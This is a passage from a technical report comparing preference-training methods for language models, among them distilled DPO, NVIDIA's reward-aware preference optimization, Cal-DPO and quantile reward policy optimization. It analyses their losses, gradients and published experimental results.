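Fisch and colleagues started all the reward models and policies from Palm-2-XS, a small Google language model, and first trained the policies with supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. For each training set, they compared DPO and IPO with several new methods. The simplest, distilled DPO, trains one reward model on the training set and distills it into the policy. A second adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and a third distills from five reward models with different length biases. As a control, they also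 added the penalty to ordinary DPO.

When the longer summary won in at most half of the pairs, all three distilled versions had statistically significantly higher oracle scores than DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally scored highest. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distilled DPO with a single reward model scored highest, and its lead over DPO and IPO was also significant. Neither finding covers the 60% set, which is the closest to the natural mix of pairs.

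The control, DPO with the added penalty, did no better than the distilled methods. The penalty alone therefore does not explain their lead, and something about training on scores helped.

Fisch and colleagues tuned each method separately. They tried seven values of β between 0.01 and 100 for the DPO variants, distilled or not, and seven values of τ between 0.01 and 25 for IPO. They used a validation set to choose the best value and the best checkpoint in each training run. The best value differed from one training set to another. For the DPO variants, it was lower when longer summaries won more often, so the policy could move further from the reference when the data matched the oracle's bias toward length.

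This tuning makes the comparison fair but limits what the experiment can show about overoptimization. A policy that trains for 10,000 steps on 16 pairs at a time goes through its 30,000 pairs about five times, which should be ample time for a decline to set in. Fisch and colleagues keep only the best checkpoint from each run and discard whatever came after it. Their results show that the distilled policies reached a higher peak on skewed data, but not whether those policies would have declined more slowly afterward. Testing that would take curves of the oracle score against KL divergence, like those from 2022 and 2024.

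The choice of judge also favours distillation, because the oracle reward model started from the same base model as the reward models trained to imitate it. Those models could in principle have matched it exactly, whereas human preferences are harder to match. The error bars reflect the limited number of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. In pilot studies the random seed made little difference, but Fisch and colleagues did not check this widely because of the compute required.

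### Results without the bias

The advantage mostly disappears on ordinary data. Fisch and colleagues also trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, without skewing the selection, and had Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the responses. Against the fine-tuned starting model, distilled DPO with a single reward model won 65.6% of comparisons and DPO won 64.2%. The version with several reward models beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%. Fisch and colleagues describe the improvements on unbiased data as modest but consistent, but when distilled DPO with a single reward model was compared directly with DPO, each won 48.2% and the rest were ties.

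Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, compared DPO with the version of distillation that uses several reward models. They trained policies on the TL;DR pairs and tested them on unfamiliar material, news articles, with GPT-4o judging the summaries. Human-written summaries beat DPO's 58.5% of the time and the distilled policy's 54.4% of the time, so distillation came somewhat closer to the human level. On general instructions the two looked about equal, since a third method, which Nath and colleagues developed, had win rates of 61.6% against DPO and 62.0% against the distilled policy.

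That third method also fits the score gaps with a squared loss, but it uses a separate output layer to predict rewards. A second term in its loss trains the word probabilities on the labels. Without this term, the method lost to the full version on 90% of 40 test prompts. This is not surprising, since the separate layer can learn to match the scores while the model's writing changes little. The loss of Fisch and colleagues requires the word probabilities to match the scores.

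Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed outside test of distilled DPO. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground-truth judge of dialogue responses, and Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters as both the policy and the distilled reward model. In some runs they randomly flipped a share of the labels. They also trained two larger policies, based on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to general instructions. The AlpacaEval figures below correct for the GPT-4 judge's preference for long answers.

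| Test | DPO win rate | Distilled DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, no flipped labels | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| Dialogue, 30% of labels flipped | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Dialogue, 45% of labels flipped | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B | 15.1% | 16.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | 18.2% | 17.3% |

The dialogue figures average the win rates against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset. The gain is clearest with 30% of the labels flipped. At that noise level, the reward model can still learn the underlying pattern, and the policy learns it from the reward model's scores, while DPO trains on wrong labels as strongly as on right ones. With 45% flipped, the labels are close to random and neither method learns much.

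Part of the gain at 30% may be due to the settings. All the dialogue runs used β = 0.05, and a larger value might have protected DPO from some of the noise. A variant of DPO that corrects for an assumed rate of label errors reached 55.0% without a reward model, but with no labels flipped it did worse than plain DPO, at 58.3%.

Results on the larger models are mixed. Besides the two AlpacaEval figures in the table, Zhang and colleagues report AlpacaEval win rates without the length correction and scores on MT-Bench, a second benchmark. Distilled DPO was behind DPO on all four. They took the baseline results from an earlier paper, so tuning differences could account for some of this. Their own method, which keeps the reward model and changes the loss, did better than both in the dialogue test without flipped labels, with a win rate of 68.0%. Its loss compares the preference probabilities that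 the two gaps imply, instead of squaring the difference between the gaps, and also gives the original labels some weight.

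## How the two gaps are compared

A policy never matches every score gap exactly, so a distillation loss also has to define the penalty for each mismatch. Fisch and colleagues square the difference between the gaps. In the same year, NVIDIA proposed a loss that converts both gaps into preference probabilities and compares those. The two losses have the same optimum if the policy can fit every pair, but they differ greatly in how strongly they penalize deviations from it.

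### Good responses that lost narrowly

NVIDIA introduced reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Most of the preference data for Nemotron-4 340B were synthetic, with responses generated by language models. For most pairs, NVIDIA used scores from a reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, to choose the better response. DPO uses only the order of the two scores.

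Some rejected responses are only slightly worse than the preferred ones, while others are far worse. DPO widens the implicit reward gap in both cases. NVIDIA argues that this causes overfitting and needless "unlearning" of good responses that were rejected by a small margin. During DPO training, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fell together, and gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on another.

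RPO replaces the DPO loss with a distance between two gaps:

D[Δ ‖ η · s]

As before, Δ is the implicit reward gap and s is the score gap. D can be any measure of distance between two numbers, and η is a factor that rescales the scores, which is needed because reward models use different scales. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward predicts ratings for five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, and takes a weighted sum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1 means that 73% of people would prefer the higher-scoring response, but this need not be true of Nemotron's scores. NVIDIA set η to 1 for Nemotron-4, and its researchers later tried values up to 100.

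In this report, RPO means NVIDIA's method. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same abbreviation for an unrelated method, Regularized Preference Optimization. That method adds a second term to the DPO loss to train the policy to imitate good responses, such as the preferred ones, and doesn't use score gaps. The two are easy to confuse, especially because NVIDIA also added a small imitation term to both its DPO and its RPO training.

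### Squared error and KL divergence

Write a for the implicit reward gap and b for the target, η · s. The squared distance is

½(a − b)²

which is the distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues apart from the factor of ½. For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA used

σ(b) · log[σ(b)/σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) · log[(1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a))]

This is the KL divergence between two predictions about a single comparison. According to the reward model, the first response wins with probability σ(b), and according to the policy's implicit reward, it wins with probability σ(a). (This KL divergence is not the drift penalty used in RLHF.)

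Only part of this formula depends on the policy:

−σ(b) · log σ(a) − (1 − σ(b)) · log σ(−a)

When the target gap b is 1, σ(b) is about 0.73. Training toward this value is equivalent to minimizing the average DPO loss over 100 annotators, 73 of whom prefer one response and 27 the other. The KL version of RPO is therefore equivalent to DPO with the reward model's estimate in place of votes that were never collected.

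The slope of each loss with respect to a determines how strongly a training step changes the gap. For the squared distance, the slope is a − b. For the KL version, log σ(a) has slope 1 − σ(a) and log σ(−a) has slope −σ(a), which gives

−σ(b) · (1 − σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) · σ(a) = σ(a) − σ(b)

Both slopes are zero when a equals b. Elsewhere they can differ greatly, as the example with a target gap of 6 shows. The table gives the slopes with their signs reversed, so a positive number means training widens the gap and a negative one means it narrows.

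| Implicit reward gap | Squared error, target 6 | KL version, target 6 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 10 | −4 | −0.002 | 0.00005 |

When the target gap is 6, the KL version is almost the same as DPO until the policy's gap, a, reaches 3. At a gap of 10, squared error pulls the policy back toward the target with a gradient of 4, while the KL version's gradient is only 0.002. Because σ(a) never exceeds 1, the KL gradient stays below 0.0025 however far the policy overshoots.

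An optimizer such as Adam rescales the gradients, so their relative sizes matter more than their absolute sizes. All the pairs share the policy's parameters, and the gradient from one pair at a gap of 3 to widen its gap is about as strong as the combined gradient from 18 pairs at a gap of 10 to narrow theirs. For large targets, the KL version therefore restrains overshoot only weakly and behaves much like DPO.

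With a small target such as 1, however, the force that narrows the gap can reach 0.27, slightly more than the 0.23 that widens it at the start of training. If both gaps are close to zero, the KL version is approximately (a − b)²/8, which is the squared distance at a quarter of its strength.

Squared error is better than the KL version at preventing overoptimization, provided that the scores are right, because it penalizes overshoot at large gaps more heavily. Drift from the reference policy depends on the log-odds between responses. At β = 0.1, widening the gap from 6 to 10 adds 40 to the log-odds, but the KL version hardly penalizes this because the predicted preference rises only from 99.75% to 99.995%. That small change is also a good argument for ignoring the overshoot when the aim is to predict people's choices. Squared error gives such differences a lot of weight, and one pair with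 a very wrong score can dominate a training step.

The scale factor η also affects the two versions differently. In both, the optimal shift in the log-odds is η · s/β, so multiplying η and β by the same number doesn't change the optimum. Under squared error, this only multiplies the whole loss by a constant, but under the KL version it changes how strongly the loss holds the policy at the optimum. For example, with a score gap of 0.5, η = 1 and β = 0.01, the target is 0.5, the optimal shift is 50, and the force against overshoot can reach 0.38. With η = 20 and β = 0.2, the optimal shift is still 50, but the target is 10 and the force can't exceed 0.00005.

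### The direction of the KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two probabilities matters. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) writes RPO with the policy's probability first, while NVIDIA's formula for Nemotron-4 puts the reward model's first.

With the policy first, the slope would be

σ(a) · (1 − σ(a)) · (a − b)

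With the reversed loss, the pull for a target of 6 and a gap of 10 is 0.0002, less than a tenth of the already weak pull in NVIDIA's version. The reversed loss also does little to correct pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. At a gap of −10, its pull is 0.0007, compared with almost 1 in NVIDIA's version.

Viano and colleagues say RPO is difficult to tune because its loss is not smooth. That criticism does not apply to NVIDIA's formula, whose slope changes gradually and always stays between −1 and 1. If they ran their experiments with the two gaps in the order printed in their paper, they tested a different loss from NVIDIA's.

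### Older methods as special cases

The choice of a distance and a target also covers several methods that came before RPO. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, work at NVIDIA and extended the method into a general framework. These are the main cases:

| Method | Distance | Target for the implicit reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | infinite for every pair |
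| Conservative DPO | KL | one finite value for every pair |
| IPO | squared | ½ for every pair |
| Distilled DPO | squared | the score gap |
| RPO as used for Nemotron-4 | KL | the score gap times η |

The KL divergence reduces to the DPO loss as the target b goes to infinity, because σ(b) approaches 1, the second term disappears, and −log σ(a) remains. This happens only when the reward model's probability comes first in the divergence. In the other order, the divergence goes to infinity, as does the squared distance.

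Conservative DPO assumes that each label is correct with some fixed probability c. Its loss is

−c · log σ(a) − (1 − c) · log σ(−a)

and its target is log[c/(1 − c)], or about 2.2 for c = 90%. This removes the infinite optimum without a reward model. But like IPO, conservative DPO sets the same target for a narrow win and a clear one.

Sun and colleagues also include SimPO, a popular variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length. SimPO fits the framework only loosely because the "reference policy" it would require has probabilities that depend only on length, and these do not form a valid probability distribution.

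The framework also allows more than two responses per prompt and responses that the policy generates during training. It is mostly a way of organizing methods and does not by itself show that any of them is better. Researchers can use it to change one choice at a time and hold the rest fixed, as Sun and colleagues then did.

### A comparison with a synthetic judge

Sun and colleagues wanted to measure how well each method satisfies the preferences it trains on. Benchmarks are a poor guide to this because their questions and judges may have little to do with the training data. In a first experiment, MT-Bench scores also fluctuated too much during training to be of much use. Sun and colleagues therefore chose Nemotron-4-340B-Reward as a synthetic ground-truth judge, using it both to supply the training scores and to evaluate the trained policies, much like the gold model of Gao and colleagues.

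The policies were Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned them on 100,000 responses from Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. They then took 120,000 other prompts from real conversations with chatbots and had the fine-tuned model write several responses to each. They used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and a random response as the rejected one.

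All the runs used two responses per prompt, and each offline method made one pass through the pairs. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 validation prompts to choose the settings and the best checkpoint. The table shows how often the judge scored a trained policy's response above one from the fine-tuned starting model. The chat prompts come from the same source as the training prompts.

| Method | 8B, chat prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, chat prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
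|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| RPO, KL version | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO, squared error | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

With two responses per prompt, the squared version is the same as distilled DPO, and it did clearly worse than DPO at both model sizes. The KL version performed about as well as DPO. At 8 billion parameters, the differences between the two are within the error margins from three training runs. At 70 billion, Sun and colleagues ran each method only once with its best settings. DPO's 3-point lead on the chat prompts is also small, because with 1,024 prompts each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

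Training on four responses per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference. At 70 billion parameters, the squared version rose to 76.1% on the chat prompts, but the KL version fell to 77.1%.

This result is disappointing for RPO because the experiment gave it more accurate target scores than any developer would have in practice. The scores came from the judge itself, so there were no reward model errors for the policy to copy. DPO still did as well or better, though it learned only which response had the higher score. When Sun and colleagues instead used a reward model they had trained on the preference pairs, even on-policy RPO barely improved on the starting model.

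However, the design also removed one of DPO's main disadvantages. DPO assumes that every annotator would agree with the label, which is true here because the judge always prefers the higher-scoring response. People are less consistent, so soft targets should help more with human labels. In the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, distillation's advantage over DPO was largest when 30% of the labels were wrong.

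The tuning of η also makes the near-tie harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues tried values between 1 and 100 for the KL version but do not report their choice. At η = 100, a score gap of only 0.1 gives a target of 10, where the loss is practically the same as DPO's. If they chose a large value, the experiment mostly compared two nearly identical losses.

Squared error may have done so much worse because it gives too much weight to pairs with large score gaps. Early in training, a pair with a gap of 3 gets 30 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 0.1. With η = 1, the ratio under the KL version is about 18, and it falls as η rises. Another possible cause is the learning rate. Sun and colleagues used the same constant learning rate for all offline RPO runs, whereas Viano and colleagues had to cut theirs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ to get good results from distilled DPO. The ranking of the two distances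 may therefore depend on settings that Sun and colleagues did not vary.

### The claim that RPO prevents overfitting

NVIDIA wrote in 2024 that learning the reward gap prevents overfitting. Its evidence came from training Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct with one round of DPO and then three rounds of RPO. Each round of RPO started from the previous model and also used it as the reference policy. The table shows the scores on MT-Bench and on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and instruction following (IFEval). IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

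| Test | Before DPO | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

A round of DPO changed the scores little, but the first round of RPO then improved all of them. HumanEval dipped in the second round and MT-Bench in the third, though every score ended higher than it was after DPO.

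But NVIDIA changed several things along with the loss. The DPO round used 160,000 pairs, while the RPO rounds used a less strictly filtered set of 300,000. The reference policy also changed, and NVIDIA reduced the weight of the imitation term. NVIDIA doesn't report a further round of DPO on the larger dataset, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RPO. Repeated rounds can help DPO too, as Sun and colleagues found with their 8-billion-parameter model.

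*Nemotron-H* (2025), the report on a later family of NVIDIA models, compares RPO and DPO more directly. In a preliminary study with two experimental 8-billion-parameter models, NVIDIA tried several rounds of offline RPO and several rounds of DPO after supervised fine-tuning, using a dataset of 200,000 preference pairs. The results differed only marginally. Three rounds of RPO produced the best version of one model, and two rounds of DPO produced the best version of the other.

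Viano and colleagues, working outside NVIDIA, compared the methods by training three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the trained models' answers with GPT-4's. RPO had the highest win rate for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, ahead of DPO, IPO, distilled DPO and Viano and colleagues' own methods. Another method beat it in each of the other five combinations of model and benchmark. These results are consistent with RPO being hard to tune, but they are weak evidence about NVIDIA's loss if the comparison used the KL divergence in the other direction.

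None of these comparisons tests overfitting directly. Sun and colleagues, like Fisch and colleagues, kept only the best checkpoint of each run. If RPO prevents overfitting, then in longer runs its performance should decline later or less steeply than DPO's when η is small, and much as DPO's does when η is large.

### RPO in later Nemotron models

NVIDIA kept using RPO in several 2025 models. Nemotron-H-8B-Instruct went through three rounds of RPO, one on general prompts, one on instruction following and the last on pairs of its own responses. For the last round, NVIDIA increased the reward scale because this gave better benchmark scores. A larger scale raises the targets and, if NVIDIA was still using the KL version, also brings the loss closer to DPO's. The finished model was competitive with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but NVIDIA does not report RPO's effect separately.

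The largest reported gain is in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). NVIDIA trained the family's 49-billion-parameter model, LN-Super, with two rounds of online RPO, in which the policy generates new responses as it trains. Its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 69.1 to 88.1, and its scores on all the other benchmarks except IFEval also improved. NVIDIA did not run DPO for comparison, so it is unclear whether the RPO loss caused the gains.

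The settings also make it unlikely that the finite target restrained the policy. NVIDIA used η = 3 and β = 0.00001, so a score gap of s = 1 sets a target of 3. The log-odds between the two responses would have to move by 300,000 to reach that target, which is far more than they could move in the 500 steps of each round. If the loss used these values as reported, the implicit reward gaps stayed close to zero throughout, and the force on each pair stayed close to its starting value, σ(3s) − ½.

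That force is 0.45 for a score gap of 1 and 0.07 for a gap of 0.1, so the scores worked as weights. The probability of a response that lost by 0.1 fell about a sixth as fast as that of one that lost by 1. This addresses NVIDIA's complaint that DPO unlearns good responses. But the number of training steps, not the target, limited how far the policy drifted.

For LN-Nano, the smallest model of the family, NVIDIA used two rounds of offline RPO, mainly to improve instruction following. Each round used responses the model had generated beforehand. The IFEval score rose from 69.9 to 79.3 when the model reasoned before answering and to 82.1 when it did not. With reasoning on, accuracy on one half of a 2025 math competition fell from 51.6% to 47.1%, although that half has only 15 problems.

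The larger LN-Ultra was instead trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt.

NVIDIA used several methods to train an update to the 49-billion-parameter model. According to the model card for *llama-3.3-nemotron-super-49b-v1.5*, RPO improved its chat abilities, repeated rounds of DPO taught it to use software tools, and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers improved its reasoning. The scores for RPO came from NVIDIA's own reward models, according to the company's post *Build More Accurate and Efficient AI Agents*. NVIDIA then merged several of the resulting checkpoints, so RPO's contribution can't be isolated.

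NVIDIA's later reports describe other methods for this. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) uses GRPO to improve the model's chat abilities, and DPO on the model's own successful and failed attempts to teach it to use tools. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes NVIDIA's first attempt to scale up reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, with RLHF between two stages of training on tasks whose answers can be checked.

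The preference stage in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) combines DPO with a loss that classifies single responses as good or bad, using labels that depend on whether the answer was correct. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained a model mainly with RLHF to serve as the teacher for human preferences. The reward model compares each response with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4. NVIDIA made these changes while expanding reinforcement learning in general, so they are weak evidence about whether RPO itself had failed.

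## Matching the level of the reward as well as the gap

Distillation and RPO constrain only the gap between two implicit rewards, so the loss doesn't change if both rewards fall by the same amount. They don't constrain the level of each reward, which is how far the response's probability has risen or fallen from its reference value.

### What the right level depends on

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, and the dataset contains only this pair. At β = 1, any policy that makes A 2.72 times as likely as B has a distillation loss of zero. A and B could have probabilities of about 61% and 22%, or about 4% and 1.5%, with the rest going to C.

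Which of these policies is better depends on the score of C, as the optimal probabilities show:

| Score of C | A | B | C | β log Z(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 61% | 22% | 17% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 15% | 5% | 80% | 1.53 |

If C is the best response, A and B should both lose probability. A fall in both can therefore be correct, but a loss that depends only on the gap between them does not distinguish a justified fall from an unjustified one.

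The optimal implicit reward of a response is r(x, y) − β log Z(x). Subtracting one response's implicit reward from another's removes the partition function Z(x), which makes the loss computable, but it also removes information about how the pair compares with the other responses the policy could generate. The gaps would be enough if the data covered every possible pair of responses, as Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues requires, but real datasets cover only a tiny fraction.

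### Dividing the gap by the spread of scores

Value-based calibration changes the scale of the score gap. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, start from the complaint that a ranking treats near-ties and clear wins alike. They also want to keep prompts with widely scattered scores from dominating the training. With ρ(y) for a response's probability under the policy divided by its reference probability, their loss for two responses is

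( γ log ρ(y₁) − γ log ρ(y₂) − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/v(x) )²

Here v(x) is the standard deviation of the scores of several responses sampled for the same prompt, and γ plays the part of β.

The derivation changes one thing in the usual RLHF objective. The KL penalty has strength γ · v(x) instead of β, so it is stronger on prompts where the scores vary more. The optimal policy is then

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/(γ · v(x)) ) / Z(x)

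As with DPO, taking logarithms and subtracting one response's equation from the other's cancels Z(x) and leaves the two gaps that the loss compares. Value-based calibration is thus reward distillation with a separate β for each prompt, and it still does not constrain the level of the reward.

If the scores for two prompts follow the same pattern but run from 0 to 1 for one and from 0 to 10 for the other, both prompts get the same targets. This is useful when the reward model's scale varies from prompt to prompt for no good reason. But if the responses to a prompt are about equally good, their scores may differ only by noise, and dividing by a tiny spread makes that noise affect the targets as much as a real difference between responses to another prompt.

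In the experiments, a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote 8 responses to each dialogue prompt and 16 summaries of each Reddit post. A reward model scored them, and the policy trained on all the pairs for each prompt. Mao and colleagues combined the pairs' losses with a formula that weights each pair by exp(loss/0.2), instead of averaging them. Before training, a pair whose scores are three standard deviations apart has a loss of 9, and a pair whose scores are two apart has a loss of 4, so the first pair gets about e²⁵, or 70 billion, times the weight of the second. Early training on a prompt therefore depends almost entirely on its highest and lowest scores, which are the most likely to contain large errors.

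DPO trained on the same sampled responses, with labels taken from the same scores. The table compares the two methods.

| Judge and task | Value-based calibration wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward model, dialogue | 58.7% | 41.3% |
| Public reward model, Reddit summaries | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| Human annotators, dialogue | 37.5% | 30.5% |
| Human annotators, Reddit summaries | 45.5% | 28.5% |
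| News summaries, after training on Reddit | 54.3% | 37.8% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead over DPO was 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on Reddit summaries. Mao and colleagues attribute the smaller lead on dialogue to their reward model, which predicted only 67.8% of human choices there, compared with 73.3% on summaries. That fits the idea that the accuracy of the scores limits how good a policy trained on them can be, though two datasets are weak evidence.

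The human evaluation used only two annotators and 100 prompts. The public reward model has the same architecture as the one used for training, and its own training data included both datasets, so the two models may share errors. The spread may also contribute little to the lead. Mao and colleagues varied γ, the sampling temperature and the weighting of pairs, but they do not report a version without the division by v(x).

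### A separate target for each response

Calibrated DPO, or Cal-DPO, does fix the level. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, call an implicit reward calibrated if it equals the true reward itself, and not just up to a constant. Write u_w for log ρ of the preferred response and u_l for log ρ of the rejected one. Their loss is

−log σ(u_w − u_l) + (u_w − 1/(2β))² + (u_l + 1/(2β))²

The first term is the DPO loss without its β. The other two terms pull each log-ratio towards its own target. If true rewards were available, each target would be r(x, y)/β. Xiao and colleagues had only preference labels, so they assumed a reward of ½ for every preferred response and −½ for every rejected one. Cal-DPO in this form uses no reward model, and its targets are the same whether the preferred response was slightly better or much better.

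To find where training on one pair would settle, set the slopes with respect to u_w and u_l to zero, with g for the gap u_w − u_l:

u_w = 1/(2β) + σ(−g)/2

u_l = −1/(2β) − σ(−g)/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives

g = 1/β + σ(−g)

At β = 0.1, the gap settles at 10.00005, of which the DPO term contributes only the last 0.00005. The method is therefore very close to one with a fixed margin such as IPO. The two squared terms can in fact be rewritten as

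½(g − 1/β)² + ½(u_w + u_l)²

The first part is the IPO loss with its target rescaled to an implicit reward gap of 1. The second part, which is new, is smallest when the preferred response gains as much log-probability as the rejected one loses, so it penalizes lowering both log-probabilities.

Xiao and colleagues typically used β = 0.001, which sets the targets at +500 and −500. To reach +500, a response would have to become about 10²¹⁷ times as likely. A response that starts with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ can become at most 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely, so many of these targets are impossible to reach.

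They can still influence training. If u_w has fallen to −50 and u_l to −150, the squared terms push the preferred response up with a force of 1,100 and the rejected one down with a force of 700. Under DPO, the two forces are always equal. In Cal-DPO's training curves, the implicit rewards of preferred responses kept rising, whereas under DPO they fell below zero.

### The missing partition function

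The definition of calibration leaves out Z(x). Xiao and colleagues require log ρ(y) = r(x, y)/β, but at the RLHF optimum log ρ(y) equals r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). If their equation held for every possible response, the policy's probabilities would add up to

Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) = Z(x)

The model's probabilities for all responses to a prompt must add up to 1, so the equation can hold for every response only if Z(x) is 1. If responses with reward ½ have half of the reference probability and responses with reward −½ have the other half, Z(x) is about 74 at β = 0.1.

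The symmetric targets have the same problem when the pairs are samples from the reference policy. The average of log ρ over these samples is negative for any policy that differs from the reference, so the gains and losses can't balance as the targets require. This problem need not arise for a small set of responses written by other models, because the policy can take the necessary probability from responses outside the dataset.

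Xiao and colleagues also argue that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, Cal-DPO converges to the same policy as RLHF. This argument also requires Z(x) = 1. At the RLHF optimum, every squared term in the idealized version of their loss equals (log Z(x))², so if Z(x) ≠ 1, the policy can lower the loss by moving away from that optimum.

The method can still work on benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-7b-sft, on UltraFeedback. The table shows its scores on GSM8K, IFEval, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). CPO is a related method that adds a term for imitating the preferred responses.

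| Method | GSM8K | IFEval | ARC | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1 | 3.2 | 58.3 | 27.6 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 10.5 | 61.3 | 26.7 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 11.5 | 60.8 | 25.9 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 13.3 | 57.0 | 27.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9 | 21.7 | 63.2 | 28.4 |

Cal-DPO made the model better at school mathematics, while DPO made it worse. The comparison with IPO is the most informative about the effect of matching the reward level, since Cal-DPO differs from IPO mainly in its extra term. In a separate test on dialogue, Xiao and colleagues improved both IPO and SLiC by adding their squared terms.

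Imitating the preferred responses also raises their reward, and CPO, which does this, came close to Cal-DPO on some tests. With GPT-4 as the judge, Cal-DPO's dialogue responses beat the preferred ones in the dataset 64.6% of the time, compared with 63.4% for CPO and 59.4% for DPO. On Reddit summaries, Cal-DPO won 59.4% of the time, CPO 58.9% and DPO 57.6%. But adding an imitation term to DPO lowered its win rates on both tasks, so imitation does not always help. Xiao and colleagues give no error margins, so gaps of a point or less may be noise.

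### Why the partition function is so hard to estimate

Setting the level correctly requires knowing Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy. The obvious approach is to sample some responses from that policy, score them and average exp(r/β).

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, show why this fails. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1. The average of exp(10r) is then e⁵⁰, and nearly all of it comes from responses that score about 10 standard deviations above the mean. It would take roughly 10²³ samples to see one response that good. An estimate from ten samples would typically put β log Z at about 1.3, when its true value is 5.

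With n samples, the standard deviation of the estimate, as a share of Z, is

√( (e^(1/β²) − 1)/n )

At β = 0.1, this falls to 1 only when n reaches e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. Matrenok and colleagues give a rougher figure of 10⁴⁰. The exact number matters little, because no real reward model has scores that still follow a normal distribution 10 standard deviations from the mean. But whenever rare high scores are possible, a small β makes Z depend on responses that nobody will ever sample.

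### Replacing scores with ranks

Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) avoids the estimate by changing the reward. It replaces a response's score with its rank q, the share of reference samples for the same prompt that score no higher. A response that scores at least as high as 90% of the samples has q = 0.9.

The ranks of the reference samples themselves are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. By definition, 30% of the samples have a rank of at most 0.3, and the same holds for any other share, provided that ties are rare. The average of exp(q/β) is therefore a simple integral:

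Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

This is exact, and it is the same for every prompt. The policy can now train on one response at a time, with the loss

( q − β log Z − β log ρ(y) )²

For small β, β log Z is almost exactly 1 + β log β, which Matrenok and colleagues use in practice. (An earlier method, DRO, has the same kind of loss but trains a second model to estimate the level.)

At the optimum, ρ(y) = exp(q/β)/Z. The best possible rank is 1, so no response can gain more than a factor of

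1/( β · (1 − exp(−1/β)) )

which is very nearly 1/β. The table gives the optimal change in probability for several ranks.

| Rank | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 10 | × 100 |
| 99% | × 9.0 | × 37 |
| 95% | × 6.1 | × 0.67 |
| 77% | × 1.0 | × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50% | × 0.07 | × 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The cap also limits how far the optimal policy drifts from the reference policy. Its KL divergence is about log(1/β) − 1, or 1.3 at β = 0.1. With the normally distributed raw scores from the earlier example, it would be 50 at the same β. For small β, the QRPO optimum is close to best-of-n sampling with n = 1/β + 1.

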